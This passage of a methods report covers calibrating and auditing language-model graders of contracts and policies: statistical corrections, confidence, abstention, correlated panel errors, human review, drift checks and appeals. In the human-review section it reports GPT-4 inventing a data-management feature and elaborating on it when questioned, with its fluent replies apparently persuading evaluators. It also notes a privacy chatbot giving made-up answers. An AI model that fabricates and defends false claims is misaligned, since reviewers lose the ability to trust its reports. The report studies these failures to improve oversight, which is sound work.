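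The federation should finish its rubric before applying the corrections below, because a better rubric can improve the grade of each document, whereas the corrections only improve totals and averages. In one study from the review, GPT-5 graded German law exams with and without a sample solution and a grading scheme. Adding both raised its weighted kappa with the human grades from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law, and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. However, the study covered only 87 scripts, and the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with the human grades.

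Nagl concludes that the evidence supports using model graders to give practice feedback, compare AI systems and assist examiners, but not to replace examiners when a student's result depends on the grade.

### How many documents to label

If the grader catches 80% of the real breaches in the reference set, a 95% confidence interval around that figure gives a plausible range for the true rate. The method for calculating it produces a range that contains the true rate for about 95% of random samples.

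| Real breaches in the reference set | Caught by the grader | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 61% to 91% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

Halving the width takes about four times as many documents. The table also counts only breaches. At a breach rate of 14%, the readers would have to check about 700 random contracts to find 100.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each group in a comparison, and the accompanying software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. Thirty labels are enough for the method to work, but the interval may still be wide.

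### Correcting a total

Suppose the reference set contains 100 real breaches and 100 sound contracts. The grader flags 80 of the breaches, a sensitivity of 0.80, and clears 90 of the sound contracts, a specificity of 0.90.

If B of the 1,000 contracts really breach the value, the grader should flag 0.80 × B of them, plus 0.10 × (1,000 − B) sound ones by mistake. It flagged 200, so 0.70 × B = 100 and B is about 143. Written for shares, the formula is

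true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and here it gives (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.143, or about 14%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real breaches | 114 | 29 | 143 |
| Sound contracts | 86 | 771 | 857 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

About 86 of the 200 flags are therefore false, and the grader has missed about 29 breaches. The formula can't show which contracts these are, because it uses only the number of flags among the 1,000 contracts. Without further information, each flagged contract has a 57% chance of being a real breach (114 / 200), and someone has to read it to find out. If the federation wrote to all 200 suppliers without this check, it would wrongly accuse about 86 of them.

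The formula comes from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the two rates as well as in the flags. For the federation, the interval runs from about 5% to 22%, or 46 to 217 contracts. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, since sound contracts are six times as common as breaches. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then adding labels for whichever type contributes more uncertainty. Under their rule, the federation would label nearly three sound contracts for every breach. With 150 sound contracts and 50 breaches, the interval narrows to between 6% and 21%.

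That is still little precision for 200 human readings. If the readers found 29 breaches in 200 randomly chosen contracts, the interval without any model would be about 10% to 20%. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They tried seven models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than an estimate from the same number of human votes alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier collection, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

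The correction removed the bias. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on Chatbot Arena, the raw estimates of how often people preferred each of six chatbots were all inaccurate. The 95% intervals around the corrected estimates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### Correcting an average

Numerical grades need a different correction. Suppose readers grade 50 of the 1,000 contracts, chosen at random, and give them an average of 3.0 for even-handedness. The grader gives the same 50 an average of 3.3, and the other 950 an average of 3.4. It was 0.3 too lenient where the readers could check it, so the corrected average is 3.4 − 0.3 = 3.1. In general,

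corrected average = grader's average on the other documents + average of (human grade − grader's grade) on the reference set.

This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. It removes the grader's average severity or leniency, whatever the cause. If the differences between the readers' grades and the grader's have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the grader's grades have a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95% interval is 3.1 ± 0.23. The readers' 50 grades alone, with a standard deviation of 1.0, would give 3.0 ± 0.28.

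A refinement called PPI++ lets the federation decide how much to rely on the grader. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as

human average + λ × (grader's average on the other documents − grader's average on the reference set).

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic correction, 3.0 + (3.4 − 3.3) = 3.1, and setting λ = 0 gives the readers' average, 3.0. The best λ depends on how closely the grader's scores track the readers' and is about 0.7 here, which gives 3.07. A useless grader would get a λ near zero, so its scores would barely affect the estimate.

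The method works for shares too, if each breach counts as 1 and each sound contract as 0. Chen and colleagues prove that with large random samples it is more precise than the formula based on sensitivity and specificity. Arawjo gives a way to calculate the benefit. If n is the number of labelled documents, N the total and ρ the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the readers', the labels are worth about

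n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n / N))

labels without a model. In the federation's case ρ² is 0.375, so 200 random labels combined with the grader's flags are worth 200 / (1 − 0.375 × 0.8) = 286. The grader that was worse than useless under the first formula now saves some work. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, where the labels are worth roughly one and a half times their number, and giving up on the grader below 0.2.

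#### A false finding about student essays

Comparing groups by uncorrected model scores can show a difference that doesn't exist. Arawjo had six language models score 860 essays on four topics by students learning English, and averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the weighted kappa between the models and two trained raters was 0.66, which researchers commonly call "substantial" agreement. The models' scores showed a difference between topics that would arise by chance about once in 5,000 times if the topics were equal. The raters had scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference. The models had scored one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low.

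With the correction, the difference was no longer significant. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of labelled essays, and the corrected method produced a false finding in only 3.7% of them.

In Arawjo's simulations of numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was usually highest when agreement with people was very good, around 0.80 to 0.90. This is probably because a precise grader has little random error to mask a small bias. The federation could easily arrive at a false finding if it used raw grades to compare two regions or two kinds of supplier.

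### When new documents differ from the reference set

Each correction assumes that something stays the same, and prediction-powered inference assumes that the grader's average error is the same on the labelled documents as on the rest. If the federation applied it to the reference set of 100 breaches and 100 sound contracts, the estimate would get worse. The grader flags 90 of those 200 contracts, or 45% against the readers' 50%, so the correction would add 5 percentage points to the 20% flagged overall. The corrected estimate of 25% would be further from the true 14% than the original 20%.

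The formula that uses sensitivity and specificity gives the right answer from the same set. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the share of real breaches changes, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. It therefore suits a reference set deliberately filled with rare cases.

Those error rates can change too. If next year's contracts use unfamiliar wording, the grader might clear only 85% of the sound ones instead of 90%. It would then flag 243 contracts, and the formula with last year's rates would put the share of breaches at 20% instead of 14%. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.70 here, so it enlarges the error caused by any mismatch between the old and new rates. With a weak grader the divisor might be 0.2, which would multiply that error by five.

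Fiedler (2026) reports a severe case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was right. The divisor was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but when Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the formula estimated that Gemma was 33 points less accurate, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, with an interval from 6 to 24 that excluded the true value.

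Fiedler recommends reporting the divisor for each source of text, with a confidence interval, and weakening the claims if the divisor is low or differs between sources. For contracts, the obvious sources to check separately are human writers and language models.

A small labelled sample can show whether an old calibration still applies. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fitted a correction to one chatbot's answers and tested it on a few labelled answers from each of several others. It held for three of them but failed for one built to be unhelpful, whose corrected scores were too high by 0.31 on average (the paper gives 0.72 as an example of a normal score). After such a failure, they either recalibrate or decline to report a score. In the same study, uncorrected 95% intervals around raw scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. But the "true" values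 came from GPT-5 rather than people, so the study tests the statistics, not whether the scores match human judgement.

### Confidence in a single grade

When a model flags a contract and is asked how sure it is, its answer is a poor guide to how likely the flag is to be right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes tests of seven leading models in which stated confidence failed a validity check every time. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined 14 models as judges and found gaps between their confidence and their accuracy.

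Agreement across runs is a different signal, though all the runs may share the same misreading. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples for each case. In one set of results on the science questions, the model's samples agreed strongly in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Other companies' models also made some of these errors with strong agreement.

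The reference set can turn such a signal into a calibrated confidence, meaning that verdicts with 85% confidence are right about 85% of the time. In this invented example, the federation runs the grader ten times on each of 150 randomly chosen contracts and compares the majority pass-or-fail verdict with the readers'.

| Runs that gave the majority verdict | Contracts | Readers agreed | Calibrated confidence |
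|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| 8 or 9 | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 6 or 7 | 30 | 16 | 53% |

A unanimous verdict on a new contract then gets a confidence of 85% rather than 100%, with an uncertainty interval from 76% to 91%.

The conversion may not carry over to other kinds of document. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested 13 models that stated how likely an answer was to be correct. They fitted a correction on one task, such as mathematics, and applied it to another, such as summarising, for 1,176 combinations of models, tasks and sources of answers. These corrections made the stated probabilities worse in 34% of cases. A simpler correction, fitted to only 16 labelled answers from the new task, made them worse in 9%. Most of the models were small, and the questions were more factual than a judgement of fairness.

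Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on new documents if nobody has labelled any of them. Two collections can look identical to the grader and still differ in how often its verdicts are right. When the federation starts grading a new type of contract, reading and labelling even 16 of them may help more than any adjustment made without labels.

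### Withholding a grade

Once the federation has calibrated confidences, it can report only the verdicts whose confidence is above a chosen level and send the other contracts to human readers. Across all 150 contracts in the table, the grader is wrong about 25% of the time. If the federation accepts only unanimous verdicts, the error rate falls to 15%, but human readers have to review 47% of the contracts.

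The observed error rate was 15% (12 errors in 80 contracts), but the true rate could be as high as about 23% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). A federation that had promised to keep errors below 20% would need more labels or a stricter rule. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses this kind of limit to set its thresholds. It sends uncertain cases to a second method of judging and withholds a verdict if doubt remains. The error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested. But the method needs access to the model's internal probabilities, and the paper leaves graded and subjective judgements for future work.

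There is also a minimum amount of withholding that no method can avoid. According to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), for verdicts that are either right or wrong, the share withheld must be at least

(error rate without withholding − target error rate) / (1 − target error rate).

To cut its error rate from 25% to 10%, the federation must withhold at least 0.15 / 0.90 = 17% of its verdicts, even if it can always tell which ones are wrong. Real signals identify wrong verdicts much less precisely, and in the table, withholding 47% still leaves an error rate of 15%. Nagl reports that in one calculus exam, people had to grade about 70% of the items before the combined result was as accurate as human grading.

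Low confidence shouldn't be the only reason to withhold a grade, because that would miss confident mistakes. Nagl lists answers that should go to the examiner regardless of confidence, including those that contradict themselves, take an approach the rubric doesn't cover or fall near the pass mark. For contracts, the federation could add to this list any grade whose supporting quotation doesn't appear in the text.

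Any guarantee of this kind is an average over many documents, so it can hide a bad result for one group. Suppose the grader does well on short standard contracts and badly on long negotiated ones. A single threshold could meet the overall target while the negotiated contracts had far too many errors, and the problem would grow if next year's contracts included more of them. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single threshold broke the error limit for individual groups in 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of groups. Setting a limit for each group prevents this but withholds more grades. If the federation has labelled only a few negotiated contracts, its readers may have to grade that whole group themselves.

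## Quality control when the grades are used

The charity now has a rubric, a grader and a rough idea of the grader's errors. It will use them year after year, with different trustees and probably different models, so it needs a routine that catches mistakes before a grade affects anyone. The eight steps below are in the order the charity would carry them out.

| Step | Error it catches | Error it leaves |
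|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the rubric and give it a version number | A standard that shifts from contract to contract | A rubric that misstates the value |
| 2. Ask one question at a time | One grade influencing the next | Unfairness that comes from several clauses together |
| 3. Require a quoted clause for each grade | Invented clauses | Real clauses that the grader misreads or overlooks |
| 4. Run the grader several times | The luck of a single run | The grader's severity |
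| 5. Report the spread | Close cases that look settled | Wrong grades that every run repeats |
| 6. Send borderline and disputed documents to a person | Many mistakes near the pass mark | Confident mistakes, and errors that the person accepts from the model |
| 7. Regrade a fixed sample on a schedule and after every model change | A change in the grader | Errors that were there from the start |
| 8. Keep records that allow an appeal | Mistakes that a supplier can point out | Mistakes in the supplier's favour |

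### Fixing the rubric and splitting it

A version number is useful only if nobody can edit the rubric without changing the number. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a hash for this, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters a single character. In the paper's method, RULERS, a model turns the rubric into a checklist once, and the software applies the same locked checklist to every document. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence, which a program checks against the text. A correction fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the results into grades.

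On school essays, one of the four test collections, GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with the human scores at a weighted kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.46 when the model simply read the rubric and gave a score. Applying the same correction to those simple scores raised kappa only to 0.54, so most of the gain came from the checklist and the evidence. Across the four collections, removing the lock lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.07 and removing the evidence lowered it by 0.02 to 0.05, although several of these differences could be due to chance. The tests concern writing quality and use older models. Hong and colleagues also warn that a locked checklist preserves whatever was vague or wrong in the original rubric.

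The next step is to ask about each criterion separately. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a free program for rubric grading that sends each criterion to the model in its own request to limit the halo effect. Simpler questions also tend to get more consistent answers.

#### LeMAJ: judging an answer piece by piece

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's work and found that they mostly check it one assertion at a time. LeMAJ copies this method to grade answers to questions about a contract, rather than the contract itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet splits an answer into self-contained pieces of information, tags each piece as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and lists any important points the answer left out. An answer with eight correct pieces and two incorrect ones gets 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8 for correctness. A separate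 relevance score falls when pieces are irrelevant or missing.

The researchers compared these scores with lawyers' scores on a private collection and on 170 answers about public contracts, 20 of which they had deliberately made wholly or partly wrong. For correctness, the correlation was 0.26 on the private collection and 0.70 on the public one. For relevance, it was 0.37 and 0.35. None of the general-purpose grading methods that used the same model got above 0.08. LeMAJ also put 95% of the private answers and 88% of the public ones in the right band for correctness. This is weak evidence because typically more than 90% of the answers were fully correct, so a program that approved everything would have done about as well.

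Splitting the answers seemed to help people too. On 150 of the public answers, two lawyers gave the same correctness score 77% of the time with a five-point scale, and 88% when they tagged LeMAJ's pieces. Their agreement on relevance rose only from 53% to 54%. This suggests that splitting a criterion will help the charity's trustees agree on what a contract contains, but perhaps not on how much it matters.

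LeMAJ's most common fault was leniency about missing detail, which accounted for 90 of the 212 wrong tags analysed. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, tagged no piece as incorrect in a set where lawyers had found 24 errors.

#### PolicyGuard: a policy turned into checks

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) is closer to the charity's task because it compares contracts with an organisation's own policy. A model turns each guideline into yes-or-no questions and a logical rule that combines the answers. For example, one rule flags a contract if its definition of confidential information covers spoken information but doesn't require written confirmation. A model then answers the questions and cites evidence from the contract, and an ordinary program, rather than the model, applies the rule to decide whether the contract complies.

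The test used 95 guidelines from one company and five of its non-disclosure agreements, which gives 475 decisions. The company's reviewers had made or checked the correct answers. The table compares PolicyGuard with a prompt that gave the guideline and the contract to the same model, GPT-4.1. The second and third rows are averages of the published figures for the five contracts.

| | Ordinary prompt | PolicyGuard |
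|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 75.8% | 93.4% |
| Flags that were right | 31% | 68% |
| Breaches that were flagged | 68% | 81% |
| Decisions that were right in all ten runs | 69.1% | 92.1% |

Answering "compliant" every time would have been right in 86.5% of cases, so the two middle rows are more informative than the first. About a third of PolicyGuard's flags were false, and it missed about a fifth of the breaches.

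Clearer wording produced nearly half of the improvement. Adding a tightened version of each rule to an ordinary prompt raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, and the separate questions and fixed logic added the rest. But tightening can also extend a policy. The tightened rule on confidential information included a case that the original guideline hadn't mentioned, so an organisation should approve the new wording before using it. The same caution applies to the learned rules in LEDGER.

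The evaluation covers one company and one type of contract, and most of the checks are more factual than a judgement of fairness. PolicyGuard also does not represent how a contract's parties, duties and exceptions fit together, so separate questions will miss unfairness that comes from two clauses together, as with clauses 4 and 9 of the storage contract, unless one question covers the combination.

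### Quotations and repeated runs

The charity can check quotations automatically by searching the contract for the quoted words and rejecting any grade whose quotation isn't there. A genuine quotation can still mislead if it leaves out a qualification or if another clause overrides it. If a grade depends on a clause being missing, there is nothing to quote, so the grader should state that it found no such clause, and a person should search for one.

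Repeated runs deal with random variation. The rewritten storage contract got an average of 3.2 for even-handedness over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.63. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the average is

0.63 / √10 = 0.20,

and the 95% interval runs from about 2.75 to 3.65. The pass mark of 4 is outside this interval, so the contract seems to fail clearly.

If the grader is one point too severe and the trustees would have given the contract 4.2, the typical distance between the grader's average and the trustees' grade is √(1² + standard error²).

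| Runs | Standard error | Typical distance from the trustees' grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

More runs make the failing grade look more certain, but it is still wrong. Only calibration against human grades would correct it.

Running a grader repeatedly can't reveal a misreading that occurs in every run. PolicyGuard made the same decision in all ten runs in 97.0% of cases. That decision was right in 92.1% of all cases and wrong in 4.9%, or about 23 cases.

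To save money, the charity might run the grader three times and continue only if the verdicts differ. This would often miss a close case, because a contract that passes in 30% of runs would get three matching verdicts 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). However many runs the charity uses, the report should include the range of grades and the number of passes as well as the average. "Average 3.2, grades from 2 to 4, three of ten runs reached the pass mark" gives the trustees much more information than "3".

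### Errors that models share

Using several models can help offset the severity of any one of them, but the benefit is limited because models often make the same mistakes. If nine models each had a 30% chance of error and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong about 10% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth. If k is the number of models and c the average correlation between their errors, the formula is

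effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c).

With k = 9 and c = 0.391, the nine models are equivalent to 9 / 4.13 = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1 / 0.391 = 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies.

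People disagreed on many of the items, so some of the "errors" were defensible minority readings. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 votes.

Legal questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

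Several things could explain why graders on a panel tend to make the same errors. Models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, and some questions have a wrong answer that all of them are likely to give. Graders on a panel also usually share a prompt, so a gap in the rubric affects all their grades. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families under a shared prompt didn't make their errors independent. Using better models may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

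Panels can still be worth using. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations to check labels for online shopping products. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed each of its members. Errors correlated more strongly within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a model family helped more than adding a prompt. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a study of sentiment and toxicity ratings, panels of two or three graders were less biased than a single grader, and larger panels brought little further improvement.

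Averaging models reduces severity only if some are lenient and others harsh. Eleven of the twelve models in Sunkavalli's audit scored the Brazilian essays below the human scores, and the average of all twelve was about 88 points too low out of 1,000. The charity would do better to add one or two models from other companies and have a person review a grade when the models disagree. If there is another reason for a person to review it, they should do so even when the models agree.

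### When a person takes over

The charity could send a contract to a trustee or lawyer if its average is within half a point of the pass mark, if the runs or the models disagree about whether it passes, if a quotation fails the check, or if the supplier disputes the grade. It should also send a few contracts chosen at random from those that meet none of these conditions, since the models can agree on a wrong grade.

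Human review works only if the reviewer can see the model's mistakes. Mougouei, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Toward explaining value concerns in software artifacts*, found that these mistakes can be hard to see. They had GPT-4 read the documentation of 1,200 programming interfaces, which let phone apps use functions such as the camera or location tracking. The model looked for ways each interface might harm users' values, as defined in Schwartz's theory. Seven trained evaluators compared its explanations with the documentation, and could ask the model for clarification or argue with it.

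The evaluators endorsed 82% of the concerns, but nearly 44% of these endorsements came only after clarification or debate. The researchers then noticed that some endorsed explanations were hard to trace to the documentation. GPT-4 rechecked the 364 endorsed concerns using better definitions and examples, and confirmed 309. When people rated those 309 again, they accepted only 229, or 74%.

| How the evaluators first came to agree | Share of confirmed concerns that people later accepted |
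|---|---|
| At once | 78% |
| After a clarification | 68% |
| After a debate | 68% |

Mougouei and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model's fluent replies persuaded the evaluators. Doubtful concerns were also more likely to need discussion, so persuasion may explain only part of the gap. Either way, longer discussion didn't make the evaluators' endorsements more reliable.

The evaluators rejected some of GPT-4's claims, and a model grading contracts could easily make similar mistakes. In one case, the documentation of a software library didn't mention the environment, and GPT-4 treated the omission as a violation of environmental protection. In another, it invented a feature for managing user data, then elaborated on it when an evaluator asked for clarification.

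Reviewers can also miss whatever the model leaves out. In one study, two people searched the documentation of 42 interfaces without seeing the model's explanations and agreed on 21 concerns. GPT-4 had found only about half of them, and even that may overstate its performance, because the two people started from a list of values based on the model's own findings. GPT-4 is an old model, and the evaluators also wrote the study. Still, the results support having the charity's reviewers read the contract and write down their own grades before they open the model's reasons.

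#### The PRISMe study

Consumers check even less than trained evaluators do. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025) presents PRISMe, a browser extension that uses GPT-4o to grade the privacy policy of each website a person visits. The model chooses its own criteria and grades each from 1 to 5. A smiley is green if the average grade is above 3, yellow from 2.5 to 3 and red below 2.5. Users can open the grade for each criterion and ask a chatbot about the grades.

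Twenty-two people in two German cities tried the PRISMe extension on a news site and a payment service, compared four online bookshops, and then explored sites of their choice. They found it very easy to use, and many said it made them more aware of privacy. All of them rarely or never read privacy policies, so the extension gave them information they would otherwise have missed.

The researchers found problems in 60 of the chatbot's 368 answers. In 13 cases, PRISMe had loaded only part of the policy. Twelve answers repeated the policy's reassuring marketing language, and another twelve ignored or left out relevant information. Five answers contained made-up information, and one of these recommended a service with worse data protection.

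Six participants wanted links to the relevant passages of the policy, and some couldn't see why a rating was low. In a follow-up paper, *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) add that the reasons given for good and bad ratings often sounded alike, and that criteria with similar names could mean different things for different policies. They suggest using fixed criteria, quoting evidence and repeating the grading to show where scores vary, but warn that fixed criteria may be too rigid for people who face different risks.

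People who wanted a quick answer or had little prior knowledge were most exposed to errors, because they were least likely to ask for evidence. The study didn't test whether participants understood policies better or made better choices, and its 22 participants are too few to show how common each kind of user is.

### Regrading a fixed sample

Suppose the charity's suppliers average 3.6 for even-handedness one year and 3.1 the next. Either the contracts have become less even-handed or the grader has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) distinguishes the two by regrading a fixed set of human-labelled documents. If the grades for those documents fall too, the grader has changed.

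A new version of the grading model can change the results drastically even if the prompt and pass mark stay the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a system used a model to select the best 30% of a set of proposals. After Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, 59% of the selection changed, and the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. The system still produced a score for every proposal, so nothing would have looked broken. The paper recommends running a test of about 200 gradings before switching models.

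A smaller sample is enough to catch large shifts. Sunkavalli calculated that regrading the same 20 essays would detect four of the five version changes in the audit at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, would take about 100 essays.

The charity can choose its sample size in the same way. If the difference between a contract's old and new grades has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average difference over 20 contracts has a standard error of 0.5 / √20 = 0.11. That is small enough to detect a shift of half a grade, but not a shift of 0.1. With 100 contracts, the standard error falls to 0.05.

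When the fixed sample shows a shift, the charity has to recalibrate the grader before comparing new grades with old ones. In the audit, recalibrating on 100 essays removed almost all of a false 133-point drop, although any single recalibration could be off by up to about 13 points. The charity also needs to add new contracts to the fixed sample from time to time, because the old ones can't show how the grader handles unfamiliar wording.

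### Records and appeals

A supplier can challenge a grade only if the charity can reconstruct it. The charity should therefore keep:

- the exact contract it graded, with its date
- the version of the rubric, the full prompt, the model's name and version, and the settings
- the grade, reason and quotation from every run, including runs that disagreed with the final result
- the calibration that was in force
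- the name of anyone who reviewed the grade, the grade they gave before seeing the model's, and their reason for any change

A person should decide the appeal by rereading the contract. Running the same grader again would probably repeat the error, and running it until the supplier passes would be a form of prompt shopping. If the appeal reveals a gap in the rubric, the charity should issue a new version and regrade the other contracts the gap affected.

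Hong and colleagues recommend records and human appeals of this kind, along with separate checks on how a grader treats different groups. Those checks matter because appeals catch only grades that are too low. A supplier whose grade is too high has no reason to complain, and the clients whose files are at risk may never see the grade.

### Requirements for different uses

A grader can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. The federation's grader flagged 200 of 1,000 contracts; 114 of those had real breaches and 86 were sound. It missed 29 breaches among the other 800.

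| Use | Main danger | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting documents for a reader | A breach among the documents that nobody reads | A fixed rubric, quotations, and a random check of the unread documents |
| Advising a consumer | A reader who trusts the headline | Fixed criteria, quotations, the spread of grades, and tests with real users |
| Refusing a supplier or publishing a rating | Harm to a company that did nothing wrong | All eight steps, a current calibration, and a person who reads the contract before each decision |

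These figures are quite good for sorting. The federation's lawyers would find 80% of the breaches by reading a fifth of the contracts, and a false flag would only take up reading time. A random check of 100 unflagged contracts should turn up three or four of the missed breaches, enough to show that the grader misses some. Severity matters less here because lawyers can start with the lowest grades and read as far as time allows. Enguehard and colleagues estimate that letting LeMAJ clear the answers with high scores would save up to 50% of reviewing time on their private collection and 30% on the public one.

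A consumer usually sees the result for one document and has no lawyer to check it. If the federation's figures applied, 43% of flags would be wrong and 3.6% of unflagged documents would contain a breach. A consumer who can easily choose another service may accept those error rates, but should at least see the clause that triggered the warning. A single symbol based on an average is risky because a policy with one alarming clause and several good ones can still get a green smiley.

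A false flag does far more harm when it means refusing a supplier. Sunkavalli concluded that none of the models in the audit was fit to make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted, even after calibration. In one set of English essays, the uncorrected models failed essays that a trained marker had passed in 11% to 86% of all cases. A second trained marker did so in 4%. Grading contracts may be easier or harder than grading essays, but an organisation that wants to refuse suppliers automatically would have to show that its own grader does much better.

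Published ratings create two further problems. Readers will compare companies, so every company needs a grade from the same version of the grader, and changing the model means regrading them all. Companies will also write their documents to get a better rating. Freiberger and colleagues warn that a service could improve its score by rewording its privacy policy without protecting data any better. Keeping the rubric secret would make this harder, but it would prevent a company from contesting its grade properly. Publishing the rubric and having people regularly read some of the highest-rated documents is fairer, though it costs more.
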